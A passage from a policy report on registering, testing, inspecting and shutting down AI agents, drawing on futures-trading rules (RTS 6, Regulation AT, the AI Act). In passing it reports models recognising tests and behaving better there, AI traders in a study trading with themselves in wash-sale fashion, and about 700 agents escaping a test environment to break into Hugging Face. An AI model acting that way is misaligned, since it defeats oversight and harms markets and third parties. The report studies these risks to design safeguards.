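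Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives authorities full access to the documents and data behind a high-risk system where they need it for their work. They can obtain the source code only by a reasoned request, and only if they need it to judge whether the system complies with the Act. They must also have already tried tests and checks of the documents and data, or found these insufficient. They must keep any code they obtain confidential.

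These conditions address several of the objections to Regulation AT, because officials must say why they need the code and try less intrusive methods first. But most agents are not high-risk systems. The main rules for high-risk uses also do not apply until December 2027, so nobody knows yet how strictly authorities will interpret the conditions.

It is also unclear whether "source code" includes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and which determine how the model responds. Elsewhere, the Act lets independent assessors examine a trained model and its "relevant parameters" as a last resort. A developer could argue that Article 74 excludes weights because it does not mention them explicitly.

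### Limits in trade agreements

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, restricts when governments can demand source code. A government may not require a company from another member country to give access to its source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using its software. But a regulator may require the company to preserve the code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure.

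If a US law required every provider to hand in its source code before its agents could shop online, applying it to a Canadian provider would probably break the USMCA, because handing in the code would be a condition of using the software. A demand for the same code after a series of wrong purchases would probably be allowed. A duty to preserve code therefore fits the USMCA much better than a duty to deposit it.

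The EU's agreement with the UK bans demands for source code more broadly, but makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities and some safety regulators, among others. Governments have also become less sure about such bans. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting a similar clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to keep more freedom to regulate technology companies.

The USMCA also covers an "algorithm expressed in that source code", but does not mention model weights. A developer might argue that weights deserve the same protection because they serve the same function. A government could reply that weights are data, not code that someone wrote.

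### Investigating one mistaken purchase

In case A, a provider's shopping agents make 60,000 purchases a day. Suppose one user sets a limit of $150 a week and asks for a printer cartridge, and her agent buys a pack of ten for $320. The table lists what an investigator might learn from each type of evidence.

| Evidence | What the investigator learns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | The agent chose a ten-pack, and the shop charged for it in three payments of about $107 | Why the agent preferred the ten-pack |
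| Permission settings | The provider's system applied the $150 limit to each payment, not to the week | Whether other users had the same setting |
| System instructions | The provider had told its agents to look for the lowest price per item | Why most agents still bought the right quantity |
| Model version | The provider had switched to a new version the day before | Whether the new version caused the mistake |
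| Weights | Very little from reading them, but a copy can repeat the task | What the agent saw and which limits applied that day |

The log and the settings are enough to explain most of the loss. The limit failed in much the same way as Citigroup's control in London, which checked each order but not the whole basket. The provider can fix the limit without knowing why the model chose the larger pack.

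System instructions are the standing directions a provider gives the model before a user types anything. They are often only a few pages of ordinary language, so an investigator can read them much faster than a trading firm's code. An agent also has some conventional code around the model, for example to check payments against the limit. If the settings had been correct, the investigator would have wanted to check that code for a mistake.

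Weights are much harder to read than source code. A programmer reading Knight's code could have found the instruction that activated Power Peg. A large model has billions of weights, and no single one corresponds to "buy ten cartridges". The practical way to learn from them is to run the model. Suppose the investigator repeats the task 1,000 times with each version, and the old version buys the ten-pack twice while the new one buys it 40 times. The update is then a likely cause. If 600 of the provider's daily purchases involve a similar choice, the provider could expect about 24 such mistakes a day instead of about one.

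The developer can let the investigator run this test on its own computers, without handing over a copy of the weights, as long as it has kept both versions of the model. Direct access to the weights is more useful if the investigator suspects that the developer has supplied a different model for the test, or that someone has hidden a harmful behaviour in the original.

Logs have weaknesses too. Some include the model's written reasoning, which can sound convincing even when it didn't cause the model's actions. The provider also controls the log and could alter it. A futures exchange has its own record of every order, but a shop can record only what the agent did on its website. Comparing the agent's log with the shop's and the bank's records would at least reveal a payment missing from the log.

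### An order of access

The most informative evidence about the cartridges is also among the least valuable to a competitor, so an authority can start with it and ask for more only when necessary. The table shows one possible order for requesting evidence.

| What the authority sees | Who approves it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the agent's tasks, model version, permissions, limits and tests | Nobody, because the provider files it when registering | The public register leaves out confidential details |
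| The log and settings for one incident | Authority staff, by written request | The user agrees, or the authority tells her |
| System instructions and the history of changes | A senior official, who gives reasons | Only named staff may read them |
| Tests on the version that made the mistake | The same official | The developer runs the model on its own computers |
| Logs from many users | The heads of the authority | The provider removes names and can go to court first |
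| Source code around the model | The heads of the authority, if earlier steps were not enough | The owner can go to court first, and the authority returns or deletes the code |
| Model weights | A judge | Officials inspect them at the developer's premises |

This approach takes descriptions from MiFID II, the requirement to try tests first from the AI Act, and the commissioners' vote from the special call. It adds the chance to go to court that Giancarlo wanted, but only for the most sensitive material. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission already has a suitable tool for those steps, the civil investigative demand. A company can ask the agency to narrow or cancel such a demand, and the agency needs a court order to enforce it.

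Weights come last in the order of inspection because a thief who copied them could run the whole model, and because inspecting them usually adds little to what the authority can learn from tests. Logs from many users are more sensitive than they would be in trading, because a shopping agent's log may reveal a user's illnesses, debts or religion, while a trading log mostly exposes the firm's business.

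The authority should be able to skip steps if it has evidence that a provider is lying or deleting records. It should then ask a judge for an order to copy the evidence immediately. In an ordinary emergency, the first task is to stop the agent, which doesn't require reading its code. Giancarlo made a similar point about trading, saying "we have bigger problems" if the CFTC planned to read millions of lines of code during a crisis.

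The duty to preserve evidence should start earlier and apply more widely than the right to inspect it. Unlike the CFTC's plan, a law on agents should require providers to create logs, not just keep existing ones. Providers should also keep old instructions and settings, and model developers should keep each model version they release. In case A, the developer may be a different company from the provider, so the law should place this duty on the developer directly. Otherwise the provider would be in the same position as the trading firms that the CFTC expected to hand over their suppliers' code.

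Deciding how long to keep everything is harder. The CFTC wanted five years. The AI Act generally requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short if a mistake is discovered only at the end of the tax year. But a leak of five years of shopping records would be a serious loss of privacy. One compromise is to delete routine logs after a year and keep those about a reported incident until the authority closes the case.

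The June draft of S. 5051 gives users the right to have their agents' records deleted. Another open question is whether they should keep that right once someone has reported harm. The old argument between Massad and Giancarlo is also unresolved, because an authority may want to inspect an agent before anything has gone wrong. The rules in the table allow this for descriptions and perhaps for tests. They would require a specific reason for inspecting source code or weights, which Massad would probably have found too restrictive.

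## Testing before and after deployment

Access to code and logs mostly helps after an accident, while tests can help a firm find the fault beforehand. RTS 6, the detailed EU rules for algorithmic trading, sets out a sequence of tests that starts before a program trades and continues for as long as the firm uses it. The CFTC planned similar testing rules in Regulation AT, which never took effect.

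### The EU's sequence of tests

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), the adopted text of RTS 6, requires a firm to have a clear method for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The method must ensure that the algorithm does nothing unintended, follows the exchange's rules, keeps working in a stressed market without adding to disorder, and can be switched off if necessary. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise the deployment. A program that only picks shares for a person to buy by hand does not need these tests.

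The firm also runs a conformance test, which checks that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems. For example, the firm might send a test order for 20 contracts, have the exchange fill 8, and check that the program records 12 as remaining. Knight Capital's Power Peg would have failed a test like this because it no longer detected when an order was complete. A firm must test when it joins an exchange, before it deploys or materially updates an algorithm, and when the exchange materially changes its own systems.

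Most other tests before deployment run in an environment separate from live trading, so a faulty program cannot send real orders. The firm can build this environment itself or use one from an exchange, broker or supplier, but the firm remains responsible for the tests.

When the algorithm goes live, the firm limits how many products the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds and the number of exchanges it uses. The firm should also watch it more closely than usual, even if it has already worked well on another exchange. RTS 6 does not specify how long these limits should last or what results would justify lifting them.

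The firm's risk managers write a report on its yearly self-assessment and validation. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, check the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies the report identifies. It must also simulate cyber-attacks on its systems every year.

A designated person must review any material change to the live systems before the firm makes it, and a larger change needs a deeper review. The firm must also tell the traders in charge, the compliance staff and the risk managers about any change in what the systems do. The review requirement would have applied to Knight's new router code, but a reviewer who read only the code would not have noticed that one server lacked it.

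### Testing at twice the peak

The annual review includes a stress test, in which the firm runs its systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If its busiest day brought 8 million messages and 90,000 trades, it would test at 16 million and 180,000. Its controls must also work under this load, because a limit that works at normal speed may take effect too late when messages pile up.

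RTS 6 does not specify whether to measure the peak by the day, the minute or the second. Spread evenly over a trading day of eight and a half hours, 16 million messages come to about 523 a second. If the firm had once handled 3,000 messages in a single second, that test would be much less demanding than the load it had already handled. A test based on the busiest second would use double that load, or 6,000 messages a second.

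The test is annual but covers only the previous six months, which leaves another gap. A firm that tests every December would not count a panic in March. Doubling may not be enough either, since message traffic grew about tenfold during the Eurodollar surge of 2019.

ESMA considers the message test fairly straightforward. It accepts that testing the whole path of a trade, from creating the order to processing the result, is harder, and asks firms for reasonable assurance that their systems could handle the doubled volume.

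This test would need almost no changes for the shopping agents in case A. If their busiest day in six months brought 6 million requests and 240,000 purchases, the provider would test at 12 million and 480,000, and check that users' spending limits still held. For the hospital's agent in case B, doubling 200 requests a day to 400 would show very little. The hospital would learn more by making the agent's work harder, for example by giving it conflicting instructions or switching off half of a test network.

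### What Regulation AT would have required

The CFTC wanted AT Persons to test all their code, and every change to it, before using it. They would also have had to run their programs on past market data and carry out regular stress tests, though the CFTC, unlike the EU, did not set a figure for the stress tests. The 2015 version required tests on every exchange where the firm planned to trade. The CFTC dropped this requirement in 2016 but kept the general duty to test.

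The Commodity Futures Trading Commission estimated that a firm with none of the development and testing measures in place would spend $349,865 on them. This would pay for 5,760 hours of work by a project manager, two analysts, three testers and two developers. If all 120 expected AT Persons had none of these measures, the total would have been about $42 million. The real cost would probably have been much lower, because many firms already tested their software.

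Trading Technologies thought tests should focus on what a program does rather than on its source code. This approach suits AI agents well, because model weights are even harder to read than code.

### Certificates from software suppliers

Firms that could not see their suppliers' code could not run some of the tests themselves. Under the 2016 revision, such a firm could instead obtain a certificate from the supplier and check that it was accurate. The certificate would list the duties the supplier had met, describe the software and explain how it complied. A supplier could give the same certificate to every customer that used a standard product.

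A firm could use this option only if the outside software was the sole reason it could not comply. Saving money was not a good enough reason. To check the certificate, the firm might phone the supplier or read some of its files, but it did not need to do a detailed technical audit. The CFTC estimated that the first certificate would take the firm and the supplier 60 hours of work each.

The firm would need a new certificate after each material change, and would have to find out for itself whether such a change had occurred. The CFTC asked how often these changes happened, which suggests it did not know how much work the requirement would involve.

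Suppliers and traders had objected when CFTC staff suggested certificates at the June 2016 roundtable. Trading Technologies thought the certificates were unnecessary because its customers could already test the algorithms they built with its software. ABN AMRO, a bank, and Tethys, a technology company, doubted that trading firms had the expertise for extensive checks. The CFTC responded by asking firms only to check that the certificates were accurate, but firms that lack the expertise to judge the software may be unable to do that too.

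The EU leaves more responsibility with the trading firm than the CFTC's plan would have. ESMA lets a firm rely on a contract in which the supplier promises to meet technical duties that the firm cannot carry out itself, but the firm is still responsible if the supplier breaks that promise. Under the CFTC's plan, a certificate and a reasonable check would have satisfied the firm's testing duty, even if the supplier was not on the register.

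For the shopping agents, a certificate from the model's developer could cover tests of the model itself, but the provider would have to test how the model behaves with the provider's own instructions, payment system and limits. The EU's approach is safer here because users deal with the provider and may not know which model it uses.

### What trading tests miss

Firms choose, run and judge most of these tests themselves, and they have an interest in passing. Some of the British firms the FCA reviewed had tested too narrowly. An outside tester could help by choosing some of the tests and keeping them secret until the firm runs them. For AI agents, the certifiers that S. 5051 would recognise could do this.

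Testing one program at a time also misses what happens when several programs interact, as two did in the Eurodollar surge. RTS 6 requires firms to make sure their algorithms do not contribute to disorder, but a replay of old market data cannot show how other traders would react. Sellers might raise their prices if a program bought 5,000 contracts, but the prices in a replay are already fixed.

The shopping agents could cause a similar problem. Each might sensibly check a popular toy's price every minute, but if 50,000 did so at once, they could overload the shop's website. The provider can test for this by running many of its own agents together. It cannot easily include its competitors' agents, so the authority or a large platform would have to organise a joint test.

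Firms and supervisors can also disagree about which changes require a new test. RTS 6 refers to "material" changes and "substantial" updates without defining either. In 2026 ESMA defined both as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Its examples include trading a new product, changing a control's threshold, replacing a data feed and retraining a machine-learning component.

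This is clearer, but almost any change may alter behaviour, and ESMA only calls it good practice to consider retesting after the changes on its list. A firm that changed its data supplier might therefore need a new test in Frankfurt, although the change would normally count as minor under FINRA's registration rule.

### Four differences with AI agents

No finite conformance test can cover everything an AI agent might have to do, because its tasks are open-ended. An exchange accepts a limited set of messages, so a trading firm can test how its program handles each one. Suppose the shopping agents use 20 shops and buy 500 kinds of product, users give 10 kinds of instruction, and 5 things commonly go wrong. That makes 500,000 combinations, before allowing for the many ways people phrase a request.

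The provider can still test every permission, because an agent has a limited number of tools. If a user's limit is $150 a week, the payment system should refuse to spend $151, whatever led the agent to request it. The provider has to test the tasks themselves on a sample of real requests, with extra cases where a mistake would be expensive.

The developer may update the model while the provider's own software stays the same. Under ESMA's list, this would be a reason to consider retesting, but the provider has to know about the update. The provider's contract with the developer should guarantee notice and let the provider keep the old version while it tests the new one. If 300 providers use the same model, the developer could run the basic tests once for all of them, much as the CFTC would have let suppliers reuse certificates.

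An agent may handle a request correctly today and get the same request wrong tomorrow, so passing a test once proves little. If an agent makes a serious error in 1 of every 10,000 purchases, it has only about a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 test purchases without one. Completing that many without a serious error is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, provided that the test purchases resemble real ones. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean six serious errors a day in case A.

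The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that some models can recognise that they may be in a test. Such a model might behave better in a mock shop than with real customers, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave after deployment. The provider needs to compare them with what the agent does in live use.

A limited first deployment helps with this because the purchases are real, but it has to be large enough to reveal rare errors. With 500 users over two weeks, the agents in case A would make about 2,100 purchases, and the chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 purchases would be only 19 percent. With 2,000 users over four weeks, they would make 16,800 purchases, and the chance would rise to 81 percent.

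### Trading tests for AI models

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as traders on a simulated exchange. The models had legitimate jobs. In some sessions they had to buy 40 lots (units of trading) cheaply, and in others they acted as market makers, offering to buy and sell at the same time while keeping their position within 30 lots. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, and the model chose its orders once a minute.

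The researchers ran 1,680 sessions, some with automatic checks that could reject orders and some with a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. They repeated the same market conditions with different controls to separate the effects of the controls from those of the market. They measured how often a separate detector flagged suspicious trading and how well the models did their jobs.

The detector raised no alerts in the buying sessions. In the market-making sessions, every alert came from a model trading with itself, which resembles the wash sales that US law restricts. Without the order checks, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions, and in 2 of 30 when it had the reminder. Haiku did it in 3 of 240 sessions.

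With the order checks on, there were no alerts. The checks rejected any order that would have traded with one of the model's own orders, so the lack of alerts does not show that the models behaved better. The checks stopped 89 of Sonnet's orders, including 16 that would have traded with its own orders. A provider that reports no alerts should therefore also report what its controls blocked.

The strictest set of controls also reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15 percent, mainly because it limited how many different prices Sonnet could offer. The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts without a detectable effect on its trading, but with Haiku it reduced trading and had no detectable effect on alerts. Controls may work differently on another model, so a provider that switches models should test them again.

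Nandi and colleagues left out of their comparisons 118 sessions in which a model gave a reply that the software could not read. That makes sense when comparing controls, but a register should count these sessions as failures, because an unreadable reply is no use to a customer.

The model fees were only $18.60, or about one cent a session, though building a realistic test environment probably costs more. Nandi and colleagues warn that their results do not establish legal compliance. Sonnet had only 30 sessions under each combination of task, prompt and controls, and both models come from the same company. The study is therefore more useful as an example of how to design a test than as evidence about how AI traders behave.

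### What the AI Act could add

*AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (Azzutti, 2024) compares the duties of trading firms under MiFID II with those of providers of high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. Azzutti's later summary of the article, *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, finds the AI Act more detailed on risk management, data, technical documentation, transparency and human oversight.

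This is a useful list of what trading rules leave out. For instance, they contain little on the quality of training data. But the summary compares the AI Act with Article 17(2) of MiFID II, which mainly covers what a firm tells its supervisor. RTS 6 contains most of the testing duties, and some are more concrete than the AI Act's. The AI Act has no equivalent of the test at twice the six-month peak, or of the rule that live monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds.

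The AI Act's article on risk management deals better with systems whose outputs vary. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they set in advance. A provider could, for example, commit to an error rate below 1 in 10,000 before seeing the results, which makes it harder to choose a convenient pass mark afterwards.

These duties do not currently cover AI trading, because the AI Act does not classify it as high-risk, as CMS points out. Azzutti would extend the AI Act's approach to trading and would rank systems by their methods, their capability and how much depends on them. The last of these matters most for AI agents, as case B shows.

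### Which steps to keep

The table judges each step of RTS 6 for use with AI agents.

| Step | Verdict | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Development method and sign-off | Directly usable | A named person can approve an agent in the same way as an algorithm |
| Conformance test | Usable with changes | It can cover connections and permissions, but needs a sample of tasks as well |
| Separate test environment | Usable with changes | Someone has to build mock shops or a copy of the hospital's network |
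| Limited first deployment | Directly usable | The limits would apply to users, spending and shops |
| Annual validation | Usable with changes | A year is too long to wait if the model changes every few months |
| Stress test at twice the peak | Directly usable in case A, not usable in case B | It measures volume, which is not the main danger at the hospital |
| Review of material changes | Usable with changes | It must include changes that the model's developer makes |

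Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that validating a model once and then reviewing it periodically is not enough for AI agents in finance. They want continuous oversight by the firm, the regulator and independent auditors. They are right that a yearly check can catch a change in a model months too late. But they mainly criticise the guidance that US banks follow for financial models. RTS 6 already combines annual validation with live monitoring, and the annual review is still useful for problems that build up slowly, such as outdated spending limits.

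### A test file for the shopping agents

The provider in case A could submit the following file when it registers. The numbers are examples. A "serious error" here means spending more than the user allowed, sending goods to the wrong address, or buying a wrong item that costs more than $50.

| Part | What the provider submits | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The tasks, permissions, shops, instructions and exact model version | The list matches the live system |
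| Sign-off | The name of the person who approved the release | That person has the power to delay it |
| Connections | Test orders, cancellations, refunds and failed payments at each shop | All work correctly |
| Limits | Attempts to exceed each limit, in one payment and in several | The payment system blocks all of them |
| Sample of tasks | 30,000 purchases in mock shops, 3,000 of them chosen by an outside tester | No serious error |
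| Load | 12 million requests and 480,000 purchases in a day, and twice the busiest second | Limits and monitoring still work |
| Many agents at once | 10,000 agents looking for the same discounted product | Traffic stays within the shop's limit |
| First deployment | 2,000 users for four weeks, with a limit of $50 per purchase | No serious error, and other errors no more common than in the mock shops |

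The file should also include evidence that the provider can stop all the agents at once. It should list every test attempt, including failures. Otherwise, a provider whose agent has a rate of serious errors of 1 in 10,000 could try the sample five times and submit only the best result, raising its chance of passing from about 5 to about 23 percent.

Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that makes a serious error only once in 30,000 purchases would fail about 63 percent of the time. The authority could use a larger sample and allow a few errors, which would separate good agents from bad ones more reliably but cost more. The provider should not have to submit all the raw results, but it should keep them in case the authority wants to check.

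### When to test again

A full new file after every small change would discourage useful repairs, so most changes should require only the tests they affect.

| Change | What the provider repeats |
|---|---|
| A new permission or type of purchase, such as medicines | The whole file |
| A new model version | The limit tests, the sample of tasks and the first deployment |
| New instructions to the model | 1,000 tasks at first, then the full sample if the results differ |
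| A change to the payment system or its limits | The limit and load tests |
| A new checkout page at one shop | The connection tests for that shop |
| A busiest day above 9 million requests | The load test |
| A serious error in live use | The tests that should have caught it, with the new case added |

The provider should also run the same 1,000 tasks every week and compare the results with those of the version in its file. This could reveal a model update that the developer did not announce. It also addresses the problem of small changes adding up, which Linklaters and ESMA both raise. Suppose the agents buy the wrong quantity in 2 of the 1,000 tasks, and each of ten updates adds one more mistake. No single increase looks alarming, but after the tenth update the agents make 12 mistakes, six times the original number.

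Security repairs need an exception, because waiting four weeks to fix a dangerous flaw could do more harm than installing an untested update. The provider could install the repair immediately, apply the $50 limit to all users and finish the tests afterwards. It could do the same if the developer withdrew an old model before the new one had passed, but the law should try to prevent this by requiring developers to keep old versions available for perhaps 60 days.

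## Enforcing registration through identifiers, limits and shutdown

Tests only help with firms that register, so a register also needs a way to stop those that don't. Futures regulators have one because nearly every order has to pass through a broker or an exchange, and either can refuse it.

### Why traders cannot easily avoid a register

A firm that ignored its duty to register under Regulation AT would still have needed an exchange to accept its orders and a clearing broker to guarantee its trades. Exchanges and clearing brokers need the CFTC's permission to do business, and few would risk losing it for one customer.

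This gate would have been less useful for finding firms that had just grown large enough to register, because each exchange sees only the trading that takes place on it. A firm that traded 12,000 contracts a day on one exchange and 9,000 on another would have passed the 20,000-contract threshold in total but been below it on each exchange, so the CFTC would have had to add up the figures itself.

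In 2016 the CFTC also dropped a plan to make firms tell their brokers and exchanges that they traded by algorithm. It expected exchanges to find this out themselves. At the same time, it gave smaller firms a reason to register voluntarily by letting those that did so run their own controls instead of relying on their brokers'.

### From three levels of control to two

Under the CFTC's 2015 plan, the trader, the broker and the exchange would each have checked a registered firm's algorithmic orders. If a program had tried to sell 5,000 contracts instead of 50, the order would have had to pass three separate size limits.

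FIA, CME Group and others called this costly duplication, and some thought it could create new risks. For example, a firm might buy one wheat contract and sell another to profit from a gap between their prices. If the broker's limit blocks the sale after the purchase has gone through, the firm is left with a position it didn't want. Virtu, a high-frequency trading firm, generally supported several levels of control, but warned that traders might not be able to predict which orders would reach the market if limits were set independently at each level. AIMA and the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy supported all three levels.

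The 2016 revision reduced the levels of order checks to two. The exchange would check every order, and so would either the registered trader or a broker. A trader that delegated its pre-trade controls would still have to review the broker's work periodically and could not delegate its kill function.

The CFTC's best argument for keeping more than one level was that the trader, the broker and the exchange each have different information. The broker knows whether the trader can afford a trade, while the exchange can tell when orders from several firms are together distorting a price. Only the trader knows what its program was meant to do. An order to sell 400 contracts may look harmless to the broker and the exchange even if the program should have been buying.

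The exchange ICE pointed out that some traders use several brokers. If five brokers each allow a trader 1,000 messages a second, the trader can send 5,000 a second, and only the exchange can cap the total. CFTC staff suggested letting brokers set requirements for their own customers. Hudson Trading replied that different brokers might apply different standards, which would let a careless trader look for the most lenient broker.

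Two levels of checks seem reasonable for futures, although the largest traders would have run one level themselves. That might have left the exchange as the only outside check on the firms that could do the most damage.

### The SEC's Market Access Rule

Some brokers had let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without checking the orders first, a practice known as naked access. The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, ended this by requiring brokers to check orders before they reach the exchange.

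A broker with access to an exchange must block orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund can run its own checks, but its broker cannot use them in place of its own.

This is stricter than the CFTC's 2016 plan and protects better against a careless customer, but it helps less if the broker makes the mistake. Knight Capital was itself the broker, so the company that should have blocked the orders was also sending them. The same problem would arise if a large shop had to supervise its own shopping agent.

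### Algorithm marks and order records

MiFID II extended Germany's 2013 rule on marking algorithmic orders to the whole EU in 2018. Firms give each algorithm a code, and exchanges record which algorithm decided to trade and which carried out the order, since these may be different programs. Exchanges must keep these records for at least five years.

Suppose a share's price falls 3 percent in two seconds. An investigator can sort the exchange's records by the code that identifies each algorithm and may find that one algorithm sent 4,000 of the 5,000 sell orders. The investigator can then ask the firm for that algorithm's change history and check whether it behaved the same way on other exchanges. The firm can switch off the faulty algorithm and leave its others running.

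The investigator also needs accurate times. If two programs react to each other within a thousandth of a second, clocks that differ by a tenth of a second may make the wrong one appear to have acted first. EU rules therefore require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time.

Algorithm marks have several weaknesses:

- The firm assigns the code, so it can make a mistake or leave out the mark to make an order look manual.
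- The code identifies a program but does not explain why it acted.
- Firms have some freedom in deciding what counts as one algorithm.
- If 30 firms buy the same faulty program, it may appear under 30 different codes.

The last weakness would matter most for AI agents, because many providers use the same models. An agent's identifier should therefore include the model and its version as well as the provider's registration number. A cryptographic signature would make it hard for another agent to copy the identifier.

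Records also matter to the FTC. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying in September 2026 that "audit trails tell the real story". But Ferguson thought it was too early for new laws, so the agency's current leadership may not want to run a new register.

### Limits and kill functions

CMS lists the pre-trade controls that EU firms must have. The table gives a possible equivalent of each for shopping agents.

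| Control in trading | What it stops | Equivalent for a shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | An order too far from the current price | A block on paying twice the usual price |
| Maximum value or volume | A single order that is too large | A limit on each purchase |
| Message limit | Too many messages in a given time | A limit on requests to each shop |
| Repeated execution throttle | A strategy that keeps running | A block after several identical purchases |

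The last control is especially useful for AI agents because it works without anyone knowing what a good decision looks like. Under RTS 6, a program that repeats itself too many times must switch off until a designated person turns it back on. Knight's router produced an average of nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order, so even a high limit would have stopped it early.

These controls transfer less well to the hospital's agent in case B. The hospital can limit how many accounts the agent closes in an hour, but it cannot set a price collar on a change to the network.

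If the limits fail, the firm needs a kill function. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order belongs to, so that it can cancel only some orders.

### Who could be the gate for AI agents

No company sees everything an AI agent does the way an exchange sees every order in its market. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that the deployer can generally access all of an agent's outputs, while a company that provides a tool or website sees only the part that involves its own service. Several kinds of company could still stop an agent.

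| Gate | What it can see | What it can block | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large platform | Actions on its own site | Access to the site | May sell a competing agent |
| Payment network | Payer, seller, amount and time | A payment | Earns fees from payments |
| Identity provider | Which services the agent logs into | New logins | May sell a competing agent |
| Cloud host | The customer, computer use and network traffic | The server | Earns more when agents do more |
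| Model supplier | Usually the requests and the model's replies | Use of the model | Charges for use and may sell a competing agent |

Payment networks are a good place to enforce registration for purchases because an agent usually needs to pay, whichever website it uses. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that give agents their own payment tokens, numbers that stand in for a card. A bank could refuse to issue a token to an unregistered provider's agent, or cancel an existing one without cancelling the user's card. But a payment network rarely knows what the user asked for, and it cannot stop an agent from deleting files.

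An identity provider, such as a company that lets people log in to many websites with one account, can withdraw an agent's access to all of them, though some websites may keep the agent logged in until its current session expires. A cloud host can shut down the computer an agent runs on, but this may also shut down unrelated services.

The model supplier usually knows most about the agent's decisions and can cut off a provider's account within seconds, but it may not know what happened afterwards because the agent's tools run elsewhere. A supplier also cannot be the only check on its own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was both the model supplier and the company running the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack after escaping from a test environment that OpenAI had thought was isolated.

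Brokers already control trading agents' access to the market. Robinhood told Adoni that its customers can limit how much money an agent can access and disconnect it instantly. A broker can also compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did.

The law should probably require platforms and payment networks to check a provider's registration, but not to judge whether its agents are safe. Looking up a registration number costs very little, while judging a firm's controls costs much more. When CME Group objected to reviewing traders' annual reports, it told the CFTC that it expected to pay about $525,000 a year for each of its four exchanges to review 650 firms once every four years. That comes to roughly $13,000 a review.

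### Amazon and the agent in the browser

A recent court case shows how an agent can get around a platform's restrictions on agents. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for the user. Amazon's terms bar agents from customers' accounts and require them to identify themselves. Amazon alleged that it could not tell Comet's activity from a person's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

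A "user-agent string" is a line of text that tells a website what software is visiting. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian hacking laws and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction. It thought Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws because the user, not Perplexity, gains access to Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the main US hacking law applies to AI agents. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it, according to Retail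 Insight Network, and the case continues.

The decision gives providers less reason to register under S. 5051 and accept duties in return for access if their agents can already shop through an ordinary browser. Amazon can still try to detect and block these agents.

Perplexity could stop its assistant even if Amazon could not recognise it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them. An authority could therefore require Perplexity to register and to keep a kill function.

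Amazon has both legitimate and commercial reasons to want agents to identify themselves. Amazon argued that it has to filter out AI-generated views before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. An agent that ignores advertisements and looks for the best price could also cost Amazon money. Tech Policy Press describes independent agents as a possible counterweight to platform power, which may give platforms another reason to exclude them.

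### Refusal and appeal under S. 5051

Under the June draft of S. 5051, a large platform can turn away agents from unregistered providers. It can also refuse agents that fail its privacy or security standards, but it must then give the provider its reasons and send the FTC a report, which the agency publishes without personal or commercially sensitive details.

On appeal, the FTC can restore the provider's access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence does not support it. This is a sensible check on a platform that wants to exclude a competitor. But the draft sets no deadline for deciding an appeal, so a small provider could lose most of its customers while it waits.

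The right to appeal covers only refusals under the privacy and security standards. A platform can also exclude an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", and the draft has no special appeal against that, though the provider could file a general complaint. A platform that wanted to avoid an appeal might therefore accuse an agent of fraud instead of poor security.

The draft is also unclear about malfunctions. A registered agent might start ordering the same printer every minute without being malicious. The shop might be able to suspend it under its published limits on use or its security standards, but the law should explicitly allow platforms to suspend a malfunctioning agent at once and explain afterwards.

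### Private computers and foreign providers

Some agents do not need a cloud host or a model supplier, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a home computer. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, that open models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones, and that people can get around their safeguards.

An agent running on a computer that nobody can switch off still has to pay when it shops and log in when it uses someone's account, so a payment network or an identity provider can stop it. An agent that breaks into a company's network doesn't need to do either, so only the company's own defences can stop it.

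The authority may be unable to fine a foreign provider, but domestic shops can refuse its agents and domestic banks can decline their payments. The law could also require the provider to appoint a local representative, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems from outside the EU. That requirement would not catch a provider that hides its identity, but legitimate companies that want access to the market would have a reason to comply.

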